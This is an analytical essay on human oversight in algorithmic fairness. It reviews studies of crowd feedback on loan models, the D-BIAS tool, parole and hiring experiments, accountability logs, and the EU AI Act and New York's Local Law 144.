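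Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) gives a simple version of this. Suppose several reviewers each judge independently whether a decision is unfair. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Number of reviewers | If each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

Pooling people's judgments makes a group more likely to be right if its members are right more often than not, but more likely to be wrong if they share a mistaken belief.

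The results from Nakao and colleagues fit the better case. The pooled ratio of 0.814 was higher than the individual models' average of 0.77, although the comparison isn't quite fair because pooling changed only the applications that people had edited. The researchers also divided participants into 12 overlapping groups by the cultural traits of their countries, such as tolerance of uncertainty. Every group's pooled changes raised the ratio, to between 0.79 and 0.89, so the overall improvement didn't depend on one unusual set of people.

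In the second study by Taka and colleagues, individual participants' models lowered the parity ratio for age by about 6% on average, while the pooled model lowered it by 23%. The larger drop seems to have occurred because participants tended to change some weights in the same direction, and averaging can't cancel out a change that most people make. On average, they roughly doubled the weight on an applicant's type of income and more than doubled the weight on owning property. Younger applicants are less likely to own property, so these changes would probably count against them.

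The way the researchers collected feedback may have added to the problem. They showed everyone the applications in the same order, so many people commented on the same ones. Participants in the second study could mark a decision as unfair but not as fair, so when the researchers pooled the feedback, people who agreed with a decision could not outvote those who objected.

### Worse, or a different idea of fairness?

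A lower parity ratio means the gap between groups has grown, but the person who caused it may think the model has become fairer. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 older applicants and 42 of 100 younger ones, a ratio of 0.70. A reviewer who believes it is unfair to give people loans they will struggle to repay puts more weight on income and savings. The lender now approves 60 older applicants and 33 younger ones, and the ratio falls to 0.55. This change is harmful by the standard of demographic parity, but the reviewer sees it as protecting nine young people from debt.

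Before the task in the second study, Taka and colleagues asked participants which idea of fairness they favoured for loans. Thirty-one of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. Another 25 chose making sure protected groups aren't disproportionately disadvantaged, which is close to what the parity ratio measures. Nine chose treating similar people in the same way. So most participants didn't start with the idea of fairness that the researchers used to measure their work.

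The researchers also used a metric closer to the most popular answer. It measures whether the model's prediction stays the same when only a person's age, gender or marital status is changed in the data. People's marks and weights left the pooled model's score for age unchanged at 0.85, so by this standard they made it neither fairer nor less fair, although the parity ratio had fallen sharply.

People also cared about variables that fairness metrics usually ignore. In the first study, more participants adjusted the weight for car ownership than for any other variable. Thirty-nine people changed it, reducing it by 63% on average, while 28 changed the weight for gender. It is sensible to think that owning a car shouldn't help an applicant get a loan, but metrics for protected attributes don't measure whether a correction achieves this.

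Still, a different idea of fairness can't explain every bad result. The model's accuracy fell after the corrections in every version. This suggests that participants were not better than the model at judging who could afford a loan, because the labels in this dataset record who had difficulty paying. Some of the corrections were probably mistakes, but the studies can't separate these from differences in values because participants weren't asked to explain each correction. The healthcare experts who helped to reduce representation bias had an easier task because they had an agreed target and could watch their progress towards it.

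### Using D-BIAS to increase bias

To show how a user could make bias worse with D-BIAS, Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of two arrows in the census graph, from gender to marital status and from marital status to income. The share of women earning more than $50,000 fell from 12% to 1%, while the share of men rose from 31% to 38%, widening the gap from 19 points to 37. Only about nine of the 895 women in the sample were high earners after the edit, so a model trained on the edited data would have almost no examples of high-earning women.

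Ghai and Mueller did this on purpose, but a user could do something similar without meaning to. They suggest that an organisation might strengthen the arrow from education to income to reflect a policy of rewarding qualifications. In a dataset where men have more schooling than women, this would widen the gender gap even if nobody had thought about gender. A user can also do harm by leaving an unfair arrow in place, and D-BIAS would still produce a dataset that looked as if someone had reviewed it.

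D-BIAS displays fairness metrics, so an attentive user would notice a gap of 37 points. Nobody has measured how often users accidentally make bias worse. The closest evidence comes from Nakao and colleagues' study, in which half the participants lowered the ratio for nationality, but they had no metrics that would have shown them the change.

Ghai and Mueller recommend checking the system's logs and choosing the user responsibly. This choice is hard, since the people who made models less fair in the loan studies weren't easy to identify. In the first study by Taka and colleagues, participants' age, gender and ethnicity had no detectable effect on how fair their models were.

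### Overseeing one decision at a time

Overseers of individual decisions accept or reject a model's recommendations without changing the model. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested whether such people decide more fairly if they know the AI may be biased. Forty-eight Americans with no special expertise, half Black and half white, read profiles based on the COMPAS data and decided whether to grant each person parole. The researchers had edited the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending.

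Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. For each person, the researchers measured the gap between accuracy on Black candidates and accuracy on white candidates, whichever group it favoured. The average gap fell from 26.6 points to 11.1, and the researchers conclude that the charts made people significantly fairer.

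This conclusion has a serious problem. People made only eight decisions alone, but 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart, and a small number of decisions produces large gaps by chance. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates, and gets three of the first group right and two of the second, has a gap of 25 points even if they are unbiased. The last row of the table shows the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which is about as accurate as the participants were.

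| | Alone | With AI recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

The gaps shrank by about as much as they would have if nobody had been biased. The gaps are slightly smaller than the chance figures, possibly because some cases were easier than others. The researchers say a simulation they ran beforehand showed that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but this is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the matter.

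The AI was also imaginary. Its recommendations were right half the time, and random numbers determined how biased the charts made the AI look. The charts could have reminded people to think about race, but they couldn't have helped anyone work out which recommendations to reject.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a much larger experiment, which used real models and was run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well or repaid generously.

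About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither attribute. The researchers had first tried to build the fair version with AIF360 but couldn't get satisfactory results when protecting gender and nationality together, so they deleted both columns, and accuracy fell from about 92% to 85%. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

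The warning made little difference. People were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

People did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Their decisions were therefore probably less biased than the generic AI's would have been alone, but some of its bias remained, and the outcome for women depended heavily on which model the designers had supplied.

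Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that people might use even a fair AI to discriminate more precisely, by taking its advice as a baseline and adjusting it to suit their own tastes. The data didn't support this. Participants' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about as much with either AI as with none. The paper nevertheless concludes that people overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred. That is true in that their preferences still affected their choices, but the AI didn't increase this effect.

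The experiment probably underestimates what a good overseer can do. Participants saw six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic AI also had, so they had no chance to catch a misread payslip or ask a question. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they were better than an AI at judging a person's particular circumstances. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

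### Safeguards

Pooling is the only safeguard that these studies tested directly, and it works best after some filtering. Nakao and colleagues excluded another 155 people who had rushed, hadn't used the interface or hadn't finished the questionnaires. Removing careless feedback is fairly uncontroversial. Taka and colleagues also consider ignoring people who consistently give bad feedback, but point out that what counts as "bad" depends on the metric chosen.

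A rule that accepts only corrections that improve a metric would have rejected the harmful half of the corrections in the study by Nakao and colleagues, but also the corrections of everyone with a different idea of fairness. People would then only supply suggestions for an algorithm to filter, and reweighing could reach the same target with much less effort. It might be better to use the metric to decide when to question an edit. If an edit lowers the ratio for age from 0.68 to 0.53, the tool could show the user how many young applicants would lose their loans and ask for a reason before continuing.

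Limits on edits are simpler. If D-BIAS allowed users to weaken arrows but not to strengthen them, nobody could have produced the 37-point gap the way Ghai and Mueller did. But users would also lose legitimate uses, such as the policy on education. A limit on the size of each edit might not bother users much, since even tiny adjustments satisfied many of the forecasters in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. But the limit can't be so tight that modelling error outweighs the edit.

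None of these studies tested review by a second person, but it could help. Suppose half of 100 edits are harmful, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the good ones. That leaves 20 harmful edits and 40 good ones, so the harmful share falls from a half to a third. The benefit depends on the reviewer not sharing the first person's blind spots. Two employees who both put the company first may well approve the same mistakes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* cites research in which groups reduced the influence of social bias, but also research finding that close-knit groups can put agreement ahead of accuracy. A reviewer from another department, or someone who represents applicants, would probably catch more harmful edits.

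*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary of the hiring and lending experiment, recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving people who oversee single decisions data on their own performance and possible biases. An employer would need plenty of data to do this fairly, because an overseer's accuracy can differ between groups by chance. By the same arithmetic as in the parole experiment, an unbiased overseer who is right 60% of the time would need to judge more than 120 people from each group before the average gap due to chance fell below five percentage points.

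## Does a human in the loop make anyone accountable?

Ghai and Mueller expected D-BIAS to improve accountability because its user has "a much bigger role to play" than the user of an automated tool. The full argument is that an interactive tool records each change and who made it, and someone outside the team then reads the record and asks that person to justify the change. If the justification is poor, the person or their employer faces consequences, and people who lost out can get the decision corrected. A good log covers only the first of these steps, and a user can feel responsible without any of them happening.

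### What a log shows

When a D-BIAS user presses the "Logs" button, the tool hides every arrow except those the user added, deleted, weakened or strengthened, and shades the affected columns grey. The log clearly shows what changed in the "debias" stage but omits repairs to the graph in the "refine" stage. An investigator who relied on it would miss the edit that probably preserved the racial gap in the COMPAS data.

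Ghai and Mueller's description of the log mentions no names, times or reasons. Names and times would be easy to add, but the user would have to supply the reasons. If a loan officer deletes the arrow from citizenship to type of employment, the log looks the same whether the officer thought the link was unfair, was following a manager's order or clicked on the wrong arrow. The log also has no entry when a user leaves an unfair arrow in place.

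If logged choices are to become part of an organisation's governance, as Vejsbjerg and colleagues suggest, the organisation has to appoint someone who understands causal graphs to read the log, and give that person the power to reject an edit or stop a launch.

Holding users responsible is reasonable only if they could have chosen differently. Vejsbjerg and colleagues warn that people who give a lot of feedback get tired, and they cite research linking quick, automatic choices to more biased models. The log would record a loan officer's name with the result even if the officer lacked the statistical knowledge to spot a reversed arrow, or the authority to delay a product that the bank had already advertised.

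Rejected applicants would gain little from seeing the log. An edit in D-BIAS can change thousands of training records, and the model learns from all of them, so nobody can trace a particular refusal to an edit. The log is more useful to a regulator or court checking whether the bank took reasonable care.

### One biased loan model, two sets of records

Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 citizens and 100 of 200 foreign applicants. The approval rates are 70% and 50%, a ratio of 0.71. An investigator finds that much of the gap comes from the length of people's credit history in the country. Recent arrivals have short histories, even if they reliably repaid loans elsewhere.

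Suppose the bank had used an automated pipeline. A data scientist set citizenship as the protected attribute, ran reweighing and saved a report showing a ratio of 0.82 on test data, just above the bank's minimum of 0.80. After the launch, more recent arrivals applied and the ratio fell. The investigator can rerun the script, get 0.82 again and confirm that the bank had checked for this gap. But the investigator can't tell from the files why the bank considered 0.80 good enough, why credit history stayed in the model or why nobody repeated the check after the launch.

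Suppose a loan officer had instead corrected the data with an interactive tool, deleting the arrow from citizenship to the loan decision but keeping the path through credit history. The investigator can ask the officer why they kept that path, and the officer probably knows more than the data scientist about why credit history matters. But the correction is harder to repeat, because D-BIAS's formula adds random noise. The same edits will produce a slightly different dataset unless the tool saves its random numbers.

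| What the investigator wants to know | Automated pipeline | Interactive session |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups did the bank compare? | Settings file | The tool's settings, if it saves them |
| What did the correction change? | Script and calculated weights | List of edited arrows |
| Can anyone repeat it? | Yes, with the same data and software | Only with the saved random numbers |
| Who made the change? | Name attached to the code | Name of the user, if the tool has logins |
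| Why did credit history stay in? | No record | No record |
| Who approved the launch? | No record | No record |

Even the settings may not reflect anyone's decision. In the demonstration by Vejsbjerg and colleagues, a user can leave the advantaged group unspecified, and the software then infers it from the data.

With the automated pipeline, the investigator could question the data scientist about the settings, as well as whoever chose the 0.80 minimum, the manager who approved the launch and whoever should have monitored the results. With the interactive tool, the investigator could question all of these people and the loan officer. The bank itself would have to answer a discrimination claim in either case.

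A short decision note would supply most of what is missing from both sets of records. The team might record that they kept credit history because it predicts repayment, that this widened the gap by six points, that the head of lending approved the choice and that they would check the ratio again in three months. An automated pipeline with such a note would be better documented than an interactive session without one. Developers rarely write such explanations unprompted, as the messages attached to their code on GitHub show, so the bank would have to require them.

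### Blaming the nearest person

The loan officer's name in the log could also make the officer a convenient person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame, which protects the system.

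One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. The reactor shut down automatically after maintenance workers accidentally blocked part of its water supply. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

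Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and that the control room's design misled the operators.

In a more recent example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and faced possible criminal charges when Elish was writing. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

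The comparison fits some people in the loop better than others. An employee who has two minutes to accept or reject each recommendation resembles the reactor operators, because both act under pressure on information that somebody else selected. A D-BIAS user has more time and can reshape the data. But even that user can't edit the graph to add information the bank never collected, such as credit histories from abroad, and the blame for that gap belongs to whoever decided what the bank would collect.

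Elish's cases are also sudden accidents, in which the press could quickly find an operator to name. A lending gap builds up over thousands of ordinary decisions, and often no one person is clearly to blame. An interactive log could change this by putting one employee's name next to the edits.

### Can oversight excuse a bad system?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, which broadly fits the hiring and lending experiment in which professionals passed on some of a biased AI's preferences. Green also argues that officials who assume oversight works will approve systems they should have rejected.

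Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the scores and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they never do.

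Green also describes how blame shifts from the people who introduce a system to the people who use it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to introduce the system.

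Green uses "human oversight" to mean overseeing individual decisions, so his evidence that people do this badly doesn't show that they are bad at correcting training data. But his worry about false reassurance applies to both. A bank could present a loan officer's session with a mitigation tool as proof that it had dealt with discrimination, even if the officer had changed almost nothing.

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which keeps people involved in decisions but requires a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency must show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide experimental evidence that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body then decides whether to approve it. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. For a private bank,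 the nearest equivalent to the council would be its regulator.

### How far do better records answer the critics?

Better procedures could answer some of these objections, though Green accepts that how much they would improve oversight is still an open question. He cites Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Staff who override the score must give a written justification and get a supervisor's approval. One evaluation found that staff corrected many of the algorithm's errors, an exception to the mostly discouraging evidence, but it doesn't show that the written justifications were the reason.

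A rule like Allegheny County's makes agreeing with the algorithm less work than disagreeing, because staff have to write a justification only when they disagree. A mitigation tool could avoid this by requiring a reason whether a user keeps or cuts a path from a protected attribute to the outcome. Our loan officer would then have had to explain why credit history was fair to foreign applicants, and might have noticed the problem.

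Records can also protect employees from the treatment Elish describes. Suppose the loan officer had written, "I asked for credit records from abroad and my manager refused." An investigator would then know to question the manager. This works only if managers can't alter the records and employees can add to them without fear for their jobs. Neither condition depends on the mitigation software.

Green argues that even perfect oversight would make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its owners could point to their quality control. This is convincing for something like police facial recognition, which many critics would reject even if it made no mistakes, but less convincing for lending. Few people object to a bank estimating whether an applicant will repay, so correcting the bias would answer much of the objection.

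### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight, logs and checks for bias in "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. However, most of the duties that matter in the bank case don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027.

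One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had just published their first harmonised standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

A private company's system already in use before December 2027 comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. The bank could therefore keep its existing loan model exempt by leaving the design alone. It isn't clear whether retraining the model on corrected data would count as a significant change. If it did, the bank would have a reason not to correct the model, although discrimination law would still apply.

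The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both.

| Duty | Who has it | What the bank would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bias checks (Article 10) | Provider | Practices to detect, prevent and correct bias |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Provider | Main design choices, with the reasons for them |
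| Logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Provider builds them in, deployer keeps them | An automatic record of events |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it, deployer appoints people | Trained staff who can override the model |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | An account of the AI's role in a decision |

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This partly addresses Elish's concern, since a bank that appointed a powerless overseer would be breaking the law. But neither article sets a test of whether overseers actually catch errors, which is the evidence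 Green wants before anyone uses the system.

These rules apply to people who oversee a system while it is in use. They would cover an employee who reviews loan decisions, but not the loan officer who corrected the training data with an interactive tool. That work falls under bias checks and documentation.

The Act has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That might have prevented the arrest in Detroit, but national or EU lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

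*Article 12*, published by the European Commission and reproduced on the data protection site RGPD, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists the purposes of the logs as identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release and monitoring its operation, but does not include recording people's reasons.

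*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors won't be enough to comply with the article. Serious failures often arise because people are unclear about their roles or don't exercise oversight, and such logs don't show this. That is a good reason to keep better records, but whether the law requires them is debatable, given the purposes it lists. No court has had to decide, because the duty doesn't take effect for another year.

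Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Banks must keep them with the records they hold under financial services law. If the 200 foreign applicants in the bank example applied over a year, six months of logs would cover only about 100 of them, too few to measure a gap precisely.

The Act's documentation rules come much closer to requiring the decision note described above. Annex IV requires the documents to cover the main design choices, the reasoning behind them and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements. The provider has to keep these documents for ten years. The bank should therefore have to explain why it kept credit history, regardless of whether it used reweighing or an interactive tool.

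These documents are mainly for public authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain them through the authority that supervises the system, which can request them from the bank if necessary. The documents therefore have an outside reader, which an interactive tool lacks. An equality body would still need staff who can understand them.

The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have practices for finding and correcting bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a metric or require an interactive tool. The 2026 amendments let more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias, but only where strictly necessary. These organisations must record why other data wouldn't be enough, and they can't share the sensitive data with anyone else. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias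 or the retention period ends. These safeguards protect privacy, but they may make it hard for an outsider to repeat the check later.

A rejected applicant can ask for reasons under Article 86, which entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The right covers decisions that significantly affect them and that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the right in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), because people can't challenge a credit decision if they don't know how the lender made it.

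The foreign applicant would learn from an explanation that a short credit history counted against them, but probably not that foreigners in general fare worse. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc also doubts that Article 86 will make much practical difference, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar right. The new right isn't in the sections the EU postponed, so it has probably applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

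### Auditing the results instead

New York City takes a different approach in Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two, and reports each group's disparate impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often.

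The law doesn't cover lending or citizenship, but a similar law that did would have forced the bank to publish its ratio of 0.71. Foreign applicants, journalists and lawyers could have seen the gap without understanding a causal graph or requesting documents through an authority. They would not have learned who had kept credit history in the model, or why. The AI Act requires those reasons, but mainly in documents that the public doesn't see.

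The law doesn't set a ratio that companies must meet, and it leaves any remedy for a poor ratio to other discrimination laws. As with the AI Act, accountability depends on someone outside the company using the information.

Human involvement can also take a hiring tool outside Local Law 144. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score equally with other criteria doesn't need an audit, even if the recruiters nearly always follow the score.

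Each employer decides for itself whether its recruiters have enough say to make an audit unnecessary, and outsiders can't easily check that decision. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may have decided that it doesn't need an audit.
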